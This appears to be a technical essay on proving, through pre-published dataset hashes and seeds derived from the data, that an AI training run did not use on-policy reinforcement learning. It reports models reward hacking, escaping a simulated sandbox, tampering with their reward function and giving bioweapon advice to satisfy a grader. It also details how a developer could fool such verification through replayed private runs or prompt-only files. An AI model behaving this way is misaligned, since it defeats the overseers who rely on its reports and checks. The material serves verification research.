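# Committing training datasets before a run begins to exclude on-policy reinforcement learning

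## Fixed datasets, on-policy reinforcement learning and what a commitment is

A dataset commitment is a short code that an AI developer computes from an entire training dataset and publishes before training begins. Changing any part of the data changes the code, so anyone who later receives the data can recompute the code and check whether the developer has changed the data. The technique comes from cryptography, where people use it to fix a statement in advance without revealing it, like a sealed bid in an auction.

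A developer can use a dataset commitment to support the claim that a model did not learn from its own fresh outputs during a training run. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer files a dataset on Monday, weights that first exist on Tuesday cannot have produced any of the text in it. If that dataset also contains everything the run used, the run used no text produced by Tuesday's weights. That would exclude on-policy reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

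### Two kinds of training

A training run changes the weights of a model, called the learner, in a series of gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how a slight change in each weight would alter a score on that batch, and moves the weights a little in the direction that improves the score. The source of the batch is the part that matters here.

With a fixed dataset, the examples existed before the run. Pretraining on web text normally works this way, and so does fine-tuning on worked answers that people have written. Let θ stand for the weights, D for the dataset and ℓ for the loss on one example, such as how badly the model predicts the next word. The objective is to minimise

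$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(\theta;x)].$$

The weights appear inside the loss but have no influence on D. However far the learner moves, the file on disk stays the same.

In reinforcement learning the learner typically attempts a task, and a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, the reward. Each attempt is a rollout: an answer, or a whole sequence of actions such as commands typed into a computer. Write π_θ for the distribution of rollouts that the current weights produce, τ for one rollout and R(τ) for its reward. The on-policy objective is to maximise

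$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)].$$

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model's current weights determine the distribution of its training examples. Each training step updates the weights, which changes the rollouts used for the next step.

Suppose a model chooses between A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns nothing, and at first it picks A one time in ten. A hundred rollouts then contain about ten As. If training raises the share to six in ten, the next hundred rollouts contain about sixty As, while a file of the first hundred still contains about ten.

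Training is off-policy when the rollouts come from something other than the current learner, such as an older copy of it, another model or a person. Reweighting can partly correct for the mismatch. In the toy case, each recorded A would count 0.6/0.1 = 6 times and each recorded B would count 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times, which recovers the right average for the improved model. But reweighting cannot add an option C that nobody tried during the recording.

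Offline reinforcement learning is the special case of off-policy reinforcement learning in which all the rollouts predate the run. The two terms are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for a dataset commitment because many off-policy systems refill a buffer with new rollouts throughout the run. Their data may be only minutes old, so nobody could have published a hash of it before the run began.

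| Training method | Source of the examples | Can the developer commit to all of them before the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on a fixed dataset | Text or demonstrations from before the run | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Rollouts and rewards from before the run | Yes |
| Off-policy reinforcement learning with a refilled buffer | Recent copies of the learner | No |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | The learner's current or very recent weights | No |

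Committing to a dataset before a run can at best rule out training on rollouts generated during the run. It cannot rule out training on reward, because a developer can commit to a file of rollouts that have already been scored.

### Why exclude on-policy reinforcement learning

Some people who worry about advanced AI propose building only tools, or more broadly non-agentic systems, which predict, translate or answer questions without pursuing aims of their own. These proposals treat rewarding a model's own actions as a main source of goal-directed behaviour. Training on rewarded rollouts strengthens whatever sequence of actions ended in success, including intermediate moves that no person demonstrated or approved. The model's next attempts build on those actions, so it can find by chance moves that were out of its reach before. After many thousands of repetitions, the result may be a system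 that pursues a score by any means that works.

A large developer has reported some evidence of this pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in February of that year in which the model, Mythos Preview, began reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. It left notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

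In a deliberate experiment, Anthropic also trained a model the size of Opus, one of its large models, on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (tasks with scoring rules attached) that monitoring or review had shown to be open to cheating. Its researchers then placed the model in simulated scenarios where another language model supplied the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and would give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the same cybersecurity simulations, the model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

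The experiment is a seriously flawed argument against on-policy training, though, because the public models that behaved better had also been through reinforcement learning. Much of that was presumably on-policy, but the post does not specify. The bad model differed in that it was trained only on defective tasks. Anthropic draws the same conclusion, saying that environments that permit or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, although cheating is not the sole cause. It also found that training environments built for alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking, so a ban on on-policy training might also remove a remedy.

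The post does not report training a second copy of the original model solely on recorded rollouts from the 80 environments and their rewards. If that copy turned out just as reckless, fresh sampling would not be the cause, and a dataset commitment would exclude the wrong thing. A model can also pick up goal-directed habits without reward, by imitating examples in a fixed dataset full of determined agents at work.

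The remaining argument for exclusion is that on-policy training keeps searching for new tricks, most intensively where the scoring rule is weak. A dataset fixed in advance contains only the tricks that people or models had found by the time the developer closed the file. Developers could fix the scoring rules instead, but Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a month-long review in spring 2026, and its human reviewers had sometimes approved environments that automated monitors had rightly flagged. An outsider would find it even harder to certify that thousands of environments are sound. Checking whether the data existed before the run is a cruder test, but an outsider has some hope of carrying it out. This argument is an inference from Anthropic's account, and no measurement supports it directly. The present evidence is a reason to want the option of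 a checkable exclusion, but it falls well short of showing that every developer should adopt one.

### The pauses of 2026

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives August 28 as the restart date for the large run. Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had resumed most of the training by August 31. Fortune (2026) noted that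 both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble.

Neither company described how an outsider could confirm that the training had stopped, and no outside check of either pause has become public since. OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external organisations. OpenAI paused training again in September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites the company's own statement as its source for the restart on October 1. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed another delay, of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his essay, but that passage concerns pretraining, which normally uses fixed data anyway.

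The closest thing to outside scrutiny came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it addressed a different question. METR examined about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was developing AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish, and that an Anthropic co-founder conceded they made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic nonetheless says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development.

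Proposals for such verification were circulating by the end of the year. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log all their computing work by type, so that outsiders could see how much went into improving capabilities. They acknowledge that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and propose further measures that they think could limit the error to about 6%. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares confirming that chips are used only to run permitted models with confirming that training keeps to agreed limits. She considers verifying training arguably harder, but sees an advantage in allowing some training to continue.

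A dataset commitment belongs to that harder route and covers only one run and the model it produced. It could help to show that a particular model, perhaps one that a company trained during a pause, was trained without fresh rollouts. It could not have shown that OpenAI's clusters did no reinforcement learning in a given fortnight, because that claim covers all of the company's machines and requires something closer to Dean and Larsen's logs.

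### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The developer trains the model and makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. The verifier might be a regulator, a customer or another government. Papers usually call the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the developer may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. That assumption is sensible here too, because a developer who did not mind exposure would have no reason to fake a commitment.

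The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter produces a hash that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

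A commitment needs two properties. The first is that it is binding, which means the developer cannot later pass off different data as the data they committed to. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a dataset, then removes an embarrassing document before handing the dataset over. The verifier hashes this copy, gets a different result and knows that something has changed, though not what. To avoid detection, the developer would need a different dataset that matches the published hash, and with SHA-256, finding one by brute force would take about 2^256 attempts. A developer who planned the swap before publishing could instead look for any two datasets that share a hash. That search is easier, but it still takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

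A commitment is hiding if the published string reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash does not guarantee this. If the data were a single label, "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Similarly, an outsider who suspects that a developer used a certain public collection of web pages, unaltered, can download the collection, hash it and confirm the guess. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing. The developer keeps the salt secret until the commitment is opened, so an outsider would have to guess the salt as well as the data.

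One hash over a whole dataset has a practical drawback, because checking it requires the whole dataset. A Merkle tree solves this. Take four documents. The developer hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34}).$$

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that the third document belongs to the set, it gives the verifier that document, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and compares the result with the published root. The other three documents stay private if each had its own salt. Without salts, the verifier could test guesses against h₄. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the set, and for a billion documents it takes about 30 hashes, or less than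 a kilobyte.

The Merkle root doesn't show which model the data produced. To check that, a verifier needs checkpoints, which are copies of the learner saved during the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. A verifier who has two neighbouring checkpoints and the data for the steps between them can repeat those steps and see whether they lead from the first checkpoint to the second. To be usable, a checkpoint must also include the state of the optimizer, the running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights. The training transcript is the developer's whole record of a run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.

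### Where the idea comes from

Shavit was working on the larger problem of how governments could check that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. In his design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory at that moment. An inspector later picks a chip, reads the hash and asks the developer for a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights.

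A dishonest developer would respond with a forged transcript. As a trivial example, Shavit imagines one who claims that the saved weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. One defence he suggests is to make the developer commit to the training batches and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by having the chip log a hash of them at the start of training. At that point the developer does not know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take its snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that ends with the weights in the snapshot. However, Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the approach to online reinforcement learning, "where the training data cannot be known ahead of time".

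Choi and colleagues developed the idea further. In their protocol, the order of the data and the initial weights depend on a random seed computed from the dataset's hash. They suggest computing the hash with a Merkle tree, so that a developer has to reveal only part of the data. They state that the protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, again because the data is unknown in advance. It does extend to a developer who receives datasets one after another and trains on each before seeing the next. This matters if the later datasets can contain outputs of the earlier models.

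Both papers treat this as a gap in coverage, while the scheme here uses it as a test. If a developer cannot commit to all of the training data before an on-policy run, then a developer who did commit to all of it, and whose model really came from that data, did not train on-policy in that run. Neither paper draws this conclusion. Shavit lists the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning among the things a verifier might want to know, but in his scheme the verifier would read it from the transcript's hyperparameters after the run. He also encourages responsible companies to voluntarily publish hashed transcripts of their large runs. This is close to a public dataset commitment, but the companies would not have to publish before the run.

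Committing to the training data before a run can rule out on-policy reinforcement learning, but being unable to commit does not show that a developer used it. Choi and colleagues give the example of methods that train several models against each other, and a company that keeps adding newly collected text during a run would also be unable to commit. A sound commitment for one model also provides no evidence about the developer's other models. Shavit gives this warning about his own suggestion of voluntary disclosure, which would not prove that a company had no undisclosed models.

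## When data fixed in advance is independent of the learner

A dated commitment excludes fresh rollouts only if nobody could have run the learner's weights before that date. A developer can train a model in private, save its rollouts, and later train a second copy through exactly the same weights. The saved rollouts would predate the second run even though they came from weights it passes through. To rule out fresh rollouts, a verifier needs some randomness as well as a date, so that nobody who contributed to the data could have worked out the learner's weights beforehand.

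### The derivation

Suppose the developer fixes a dataset D and the training settings M at time t₀. After t₀ somebody draws a random seed s, the number from which a random number generator starts. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A public generator G turns the seed into the starting weights W₀. Each training step then applies an update rule U to the current weights and the next batch:

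$$W_0=G(s),\qquad W_{k+1}=U(W_k,B_k;M),\qquad B_k\subset D.$$

Substituting each step into the next gives, for every k,

$$W_k=F_k(D,s,M),$$

apart from small rounding differences between machines. Now suppose that some example in D were a rollout from W_k. Whoever put it there must have run W_k before t₀, and to compute W_k they would have needed s, which nobody had drawn yet. They could have guessed, but if s consists of 256 random bits, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. So no example in D came from any weights in the run. On-policy reinforcement learning takes its examples from exactly those weights, so the run was not on-policy.

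The derivation is an inference that joins parts of the schemes of Choi and colleagues and Shavit.

The update rule U may score committed text with the learner, but it must not use the learner to generate new text. Without this restriction, on-policy training from a fixed list of prompts would fit the equations above, because a program that samples text from the learner with a seeded generator is also a function of D, s and M. The program may still compute other quantities during the run. For example, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, periodically copy the learner's weights into a reference model and compare the learner with it in the loss. A run on a fixed file could do the same without adding any text to the file.

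D is statistically independent of the seed, and therefore of the initial weights W₀, but the derivation does not make it independent of the learner throughout the run. Later weights depend on D because they are trained on it, and a well-trained learner may write sentences very similar to those in the file.

### Conditions for the argument

The commitment has to cover all the training data. If the developer commits only to prompts and the learner writes the answers during the run, the hash is valid but does not exclude on-policy reinforcement learning. The commitment also has to include rewards and labels, because a person who scores the text during the run could look at the learner first and adjust the scores.

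The developer has to publish the dataset file's hash before training starts. If the hash comes an hour late, the file may contain rollouts that the learner generated during that hour.

Data fixed in advance is independent of the learner only if the people and programs that wrote or selected it had no access to the starting weights, W₀. For example, a developer with W₀ could run the model on a collection of human writing and keep only the passages it predicts badly. The resulting dataset would depend on W₀ even though people wrote all of it.

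Shared starting weights can also strengthen the effect of training a model on a file of another model's outputs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained language models on number sequences from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the preference for that animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points if teacher and student came from the same model, 6.0 if they shared starting weights but not the order of their training data, and 0.8 if they shared neither. Shared starting weights did not strengthen the effect in OLMo, another family of models, and some transfer occurred without them in both families. Keeping the starting weights unknown may therefore weaken transfer between models through a file, but does not block it.

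Finally, the declared run has to be the run that produced the model. A developer could follow every rule in one run and release the weights from a different one, or add undeclared data to the declared run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show all the expected traces of the declared data and also have trained on undeclared data.

### The pre-recorded run

A developer that chooses the starting weights can meet every other condition honestly and still train a model on-policy. It first runs reinforcement learning in private, saving each batch of rollouts with its rewards, and then commits to the saved rollouts as an ordinary dataset. In the public run, the developer starts from the same weights, reads the batches in the same order and multiplies each example's gradient by the recorded reward.

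This works because the gradient of reinforcement learning is a weighted version of the gradient of supervised learning. Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, proves that policy gradient methods amount to supervised learning with rewards in place of labels. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes practical use of the connection. The paper (2026) takes a gradient designed for live sampling,

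$$g=\frac{\hat A_1\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\cdots+\hat A_n\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)}{n},$$

and applies it to recorded answers from an unknown source. Here x is the problem, y_i is one of n answers and Â_i is its advantage, a measure of how much better the answer scored than the others. The formula is the same whether the learner wrote y_i a second ago or the developer read it from a disk.

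A minimal example is a policy with one parameter, the logit z, that picks action A with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and action B otherwise. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. With a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, adds 1 − σ(z) to the logit whenever the policy picks A and leaves it unchanged after B. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same learning rate in a one-parameter illustration and warns that it is far too large for practical use.

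In the private run, the logit starts at 0, so the chance of A is 0.50. The policy picks A, and the first update raises the logit to 0.50. The chance of A is now 0.62. The policy picks A again, and the second update adds 0.38, which brings the logit to 0.88. The developer writes "A, reward 1" in the file twice. A supervised training program that starts at 0 and reads the file makes the same two updates and also reaches 0.88.

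| Run | Start | After the first record | After the second record | Chance that this policy would pick A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private run with live sampling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Replay from the same start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Replay from a different start | −1 | −0.27 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The last row shows what changes when the developer cannot choose the starting logit. Training on the file still raises the logit, but the policy that starts at −1 did not produce the file. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that rollouts from a different policy give a biased estimate of the policy gradient. Here, a live learner at −1 picks A only 27% of the time, so its first update averages 0.20. A policy at 0 picks A half the time, so replaying its records from −1 would give an average first update of 0.37.

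The two As could plausibly have come from either policy. A long answer gives stronger evidence of which policy wrote it, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Zhang and Zhang describe how small differences at individual tokens accumulate over a long response. If the learner gave each of 1,000 tokens 90% of the probability that the true source gave it, the learner would be more than 10⁴⁵ times less likely than the source to write the whole answer.

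Every recorded reward in the example is 1, so the replay is indistinguishable from supervised training on a file of good answers. Many real methods leave more traces because they compare answers within a group and give below-average ones negative weights, which would be odd in a file of demonstrations. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, also store the probability each token had when it was generated, because their algorithm needs it later. A developer could avoid these traces by using simpler algorithms in the private run.

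The deception is fairly inexpensive because a replay skips generating rollouts, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, reports takes up most of the training time. Shavit allows for a developer who would pay double the cost of a run to break a rule undetected, and a pre-recorded run should usually cost less than that.

Checking the public run more closely would not reveal that its weights had been computed before. The timestamp is accurate, the hash matches and each checkpoint follows from the one before. Liu and Sharma give their verifier the full initial training state and a signed record of every update, and the system replays a random selection of them. A pre-recorded run should pass, since every update in it is genuine.

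### Deriving the seed from the dataset

Choi and colleagues take the choice of starting weights away from the developer. In their protocol the developer hashes each of the examples d₁ to d_a, joins the hashes together with a number called s_rand and hashes the result:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{rand}\big).$$

The developer picks a 32-bit value, s_rand, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and a second turns s into the order of the examples. A verifier who has only the hashes of the examples can recompute s and check both the starting weights and the order.

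Changing a single bit of one example gives a new seed, and with it unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. This defeats the pre-recorded run by making it circular. Write Φ(s) for the file of rollouts that reinforcement learning would record if it started from seed s. The developer needs a dataset that satisfies

$$D=\Phi\big(s(D)\big).$$

The trainer needs the seed to produce the rollouts, but it can't compute the seed until it has the rollouts. If it picks a seed anyway, completes the private run and hashes the rollouts, it gets a different seed. It can then try all 2³² values of s_rand to look for the seed it started with, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so the chance of success is about one in 2²²⁴.

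The derivation required a random draw after t₀, and a seed computed from the dataset involves no such draw. The developer can compute the starting weights as soon as the file is complete, perhaps days before publishing the hash. However, if it then alters the data, the starting weights change too. Mixing in a number from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable values, would literally satisfy the derivation's requirement.

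These odds assume that all 256 bits of the hash reach the generator, but a careless implementation could lose some of them. If the training code accepts only a 32-bit seed and the developer shortens s to fit, the search over s_rand has about a 63% chance of matching the private run's seed. If it fails, the developer can add a space to one document and search again. A verifier should therefore check both the seed and how the training code uses it. Shavit suggested starting every run from a known generator and a short seed. That would confirm that the starting weights are random, but on its own it would not stop a developer from choosing the seed first and making the data afterwards.

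### Trying many seeds

Only computing power limits how many attempts the developer can make. The 32 bits of s_rand allow 2³² attempts, and every harmless edit to the data allows another 2³². Choi and colleagues argue that a developer who wants two seeds that give similar starting weights or similar data orders can do no better than guess and check. They model the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are perfectly random, and concede that no real hash function is one.

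Guessing helps a developer very little in a large run. About half of a network's starting weights are positive and half negative, so searching every value of s_rand could be expected to find one that gives 32 chosen weights the signs the developer wants, but even a small model like GPT-2 has 124 million weights.

The data order is similarly hard to manipulate. Suppose a private run produced 10,000 rollouts, and the developer wants the public run to read them in roughly the same order, so that early rollouts arrive early. The rank correlation between two random orders of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the best of 2³² random orders would reach a correlation of only about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match.

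The developer could also do several full runs with different values of s_rand and release only the best model. This lets results influence the released weights, but choosing the best of 64 runs conveys at most six bits of information and takes 64 times the compute of one run. Publishing s_rand together with the dataset hash would prevent even this selection.

### The hardness argument

A developer might try to match only the final weights of a private reinforcement learning run it has already completed, without replaying the run. It would look for a seed from which honest training on some innocent dataset ends near those weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible, because the number of seeds to try would grow faster than any fixed power of the number of weights.

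The units in a hidden layer of 100 can be relabelled in 100! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Relabelling them, and rearranging their connections to match, gives a different list of weights but exactly the same output for every input. Ordinary gradient descent preserves the relabelling, so a relabelled start leads to the relabelled end point. Common initialisation methods make all the relabelled starts equally likely, so the relabelled end points are equally likely too. If these end points are all more than a distance 2r apart, at most one can lie within r of the target weights, and the developer's chance of landing that close on a given attempt is at most about one in 10¹⁵⁸.

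The argument fails for some models. A linear model that can fit its data exactly has a single best solution, and training gets close to it from any start. A two-layer network trained on data that covers the whole input space with every label equal to 0 always ends with all its weights at 0. Relabelling the network's units then changes nothing, so the end points coincide instead of lying far apart. Choi and colleagues leave to future work the question of which assumptions rule out such cases, but note that anyone with a particular model can relabel its units and measure the distances. The argument might also fail for data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction from almost any start, though they know of no way to make such data.

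The argument seems persuasive for large neural networks, but it concerns weights, while rollouts depend on behaviour. Relabelled networks have very different weights but produce exactly the same text. So a developer could generate rollouts with a private model trained from one seed, then use them to train a public model from another. If both models went through similar stages of behaviour, the rollouts might be close to what the public model would have written at each stage. The seed therefore guarantees that the learner did not write the examples, but the learner might still have written similar ones. This is an inference from the symmetry, and it could be tested by training two models from different seeds and measuring how likely each is to produce the other's rollouts at the same stage.

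### Fine-tuning from known weights

Reinforcement learning on language models normally starts from a pretrained model, whose weights the developer knows and may have had for months. This violates the condition that the makers of the data must not know the starting weights. The seed then controls only the order of the data.

The developer can sample 10,000 rollouts from the starting model, score them, publish the hash and begin the run. All the rollouts came from the starting weights, which are still the learner's weights at the first update. That update is therefore exactly on-policy whichever rollouts the seeded shuffle puts in the first batch, even though the commitment is complete and the timestamp is accurate. In the one-logit example, both records are identical, so the logit goes from 0 to 0.50 and then to 0.88 in either order.

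The rollouts begin to go stale after the first update, but slowly. Tian and colleagues count how many updates a developer makes from one set of rollouts before collecting new ones. The number is one in strict on-policy training, and they note that it is typically about four in standard implementations of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. By that practical standard, the first four updates of a fine-tuning run on committed rollouts are effectively on-policy.

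*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested up to 16 updates per set of rollouts on Qwen3-8B-Base. Its method for checking individual tokens still accepted 80% to 95% of them as effectively on-policy. But average accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates rose from 4 to 16, which made the rollouts staler. How much accuracy falls depends on the method. Zhang and Zhang report that theirs kept its accuracy when they raised the number of updates from 8 to 128, while accuracy declined for the two methods they compared it with.

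Tian and colleagues made far more updates from each set, 1,024. With the usual limits on how strongly one example can affect an update, the learner stopped improving at a lower accuracy. With looser limits, it learned quickly at first and later collapsed. They traced the collapse to failed answers that the learner had become very unlikely to write, and prevented it by ignoring those answers. After four such stages, average accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO on four of five models. The starting model wrote all the rollouts for the first stage, so a developer could have committed to that stage's data in advance. The later stages used new rollouts from the updated learner, so the final results don't show what the first stage could achieve alone.

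Deriving the data order from the dataset still has some value in fine-tuning, because it prevents the developer from replaying a private run. A developer who chose the order could replay an entire private run from the known weights, and every update would be on-policy up to rounding differences. When the seed sets the order, the developer cannot put the rollouts from step 500 of the private run at step 500 of the public one, and from the second update onwards the learner takes a different path than it did in the private run.

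This protection needs a reasonably large dataset. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer must not be able to use brute force to find an s_rand value that gives a chosen order. Twelve examples have about 479 million possible orders and s_rand has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the developer could expect to find several values that give the order it wants.

The protocol also lets a developer use a randomised curriculum, which may be riskier for this purpose. If the curriculum fixes the order of the stages and shuffles data only within each stage, the developer can train privately on the first stage, sample rollouts from the resulting model for the second stage, and so on. It then commits to all the stages at once. In the public run, the learner reaches each stage after training on the same data in a different order, so it may behave much like the private model that generated that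 stage's rollouts. The four-stage method of Tian and colleagues seems well suited to this approach, though nobody appears to have tried it. A verifier can prevent this approach by requiring a single shuffle across the whole dataset.

Adding randomness to the starting weights is less promising. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The seed could set the adapter's initial values, but an adapter normally starts with no effect on the output, so the starting model would produce the same rollouts whatever the seed. Random changes large enough to alter the model's behaviour substantially would damage what it learned in pretraining.

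Publishing a hash of the starting weights doesn't ensure that the data is independent of the model either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that publishes this hash along with a hash of the dataset and a public seed. The hash of the weights stops the developer from later claiming that it started from a different model, but whoever produced the data could still have known the starting model.

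Shavit worried that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last had ended, so he proposed requiring every run to begin from pseudorandom weights. Here, that would mean one commitment covering both pretraining and fine-tuning, made before either begins. The full derivation would then apply, but the developer could not revise its fine-tuning data after seeing how the model turned out. The protocol of Choi and colleagues for datasets that arrive one after another avoids this restriction, since each new dataset only changes the order of the data from then on. But training continues from the existing weights, which the developer knows when it prepares the next dataset.

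## What the hash must cover

A genuine, correctly dated hash of a dataset file can fail to exclude on-policy reinforcement learning, because the text a model learns from is often not in the file. In the derivation, the weights at every step depended only on the committed data, the seed and the settings. A real training program may read other inputs while it runs, and any of them could carry the model's current behaviour into its next update.

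### Files that contain only prompts

The most important case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or coding exercises with tests. As in supervised training, the developer starts from a fixed file. A record might hold the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the expected answer, 408. During the run, the model writes its own worked solutions, usually several per question, and the program compares each final answer with 408.

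Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set the gradients of the two kinds of training side by side. Without the sums over individual tokens, they are

$$g_{\text{supervised}}=\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\,[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)],$$

$$g_{\text{verifiable}}=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\;o\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\,[m\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)].$$

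Here q is a prompt, o is a response, π_old is a recent copy of the learner and m is a coefficient that depends mainly on the reward. A hash fixes D in both formulas, but in the second one D contains only the prompts and the answer checks.

Suppose the committed file has 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, or one million tokens in total. If the learner makes 16 attempts of 2,000 tokens at every prompt on each of ten passes, it generates 3.2 billion tokens of training text that the hash does not cover. The developer could truthfully say that it committed to its training dataset before the run, even though the run was on-policy.

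A verifier can start by checking which columns the dataset file contains. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, uses the term "prompt-only" for files that contain prompts without completions. The library's trainers for GRPO and several other algorithms take such files, whereas its supervised trainer takes whole texts or prompts with completions. If a file has only prompts, something has to generate the completions during the run. But a file with completions doesn't rule out on-policy training, because the training code may ignore them. The guide shows how to make a prompt-only dataset by deleting the completion column, and a developer's code could do the same after the developer publishes the hash.

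Even a hash of every token in a collection of ordinary text does not rule out on-policy reinforcement learning. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to normal pretraining documents. At one position in each document, the model generates several chains of reasoning before predicting the next token. Each chain's reward depends on how much it raises the probability of the actual next token, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. The updates act only on the reasoning tokens, none of which are in the hashed file.

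The method worked well enough that a developer might want to use it. It raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same tokens raised it to 30.9. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a similar method with a simpler reward, which the learner earns if the token it predicts matches the text. The paper calls its rollouts on-policy.

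A verifier can't count on detecting any of this in the finished model. Liu and colleagues built an audit that compares a model before and after training with verifiable rewards. It ranked a prompt from the training file above an unused one roughly 80% of the time, but their auditor already knows that the developer used this kind of training and only needs to identify the prompts.

### Simulators and hidden calls to a model

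Committing to a simulator doesn't exclude on-policy reinforcement learning either. AWS's *Creating assets for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes a cloud service in which each prompt in the prompt file starts one rollout. The learner acts over one or more turns, for example by running database queries and reading the results, and a function scores the whole episode. A sample row for the database task contains the question, the layout of the database and a correct query. A developer could commit to the row, the scoring function and all of the database software. That would fix how the database responds, but the learner would still choose its own queries and train on them.

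AWS also recommends encrypting sensitive prompts, which its service passes on without inspection. A verifier who opened an encrypted row couldn't tell whether it contained a finished answer or an instruction to generate one. The developer should therefore hash the decrypted rows.

Calls to a model can also be inside code that looks like routine data handling. A data loader, the part of the program that fetches the next batch, might have the latest checkpoint paraphrase each document before the learner trains on it. Or it might send the learner's drafts to a commercial model for correction. In both cases the source documents would still match the published hash.

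### A test for live feedback

The test for all of these cases is whether the run could finish on a machine that holds only the committed files, has no network connection and never samples from the learner.

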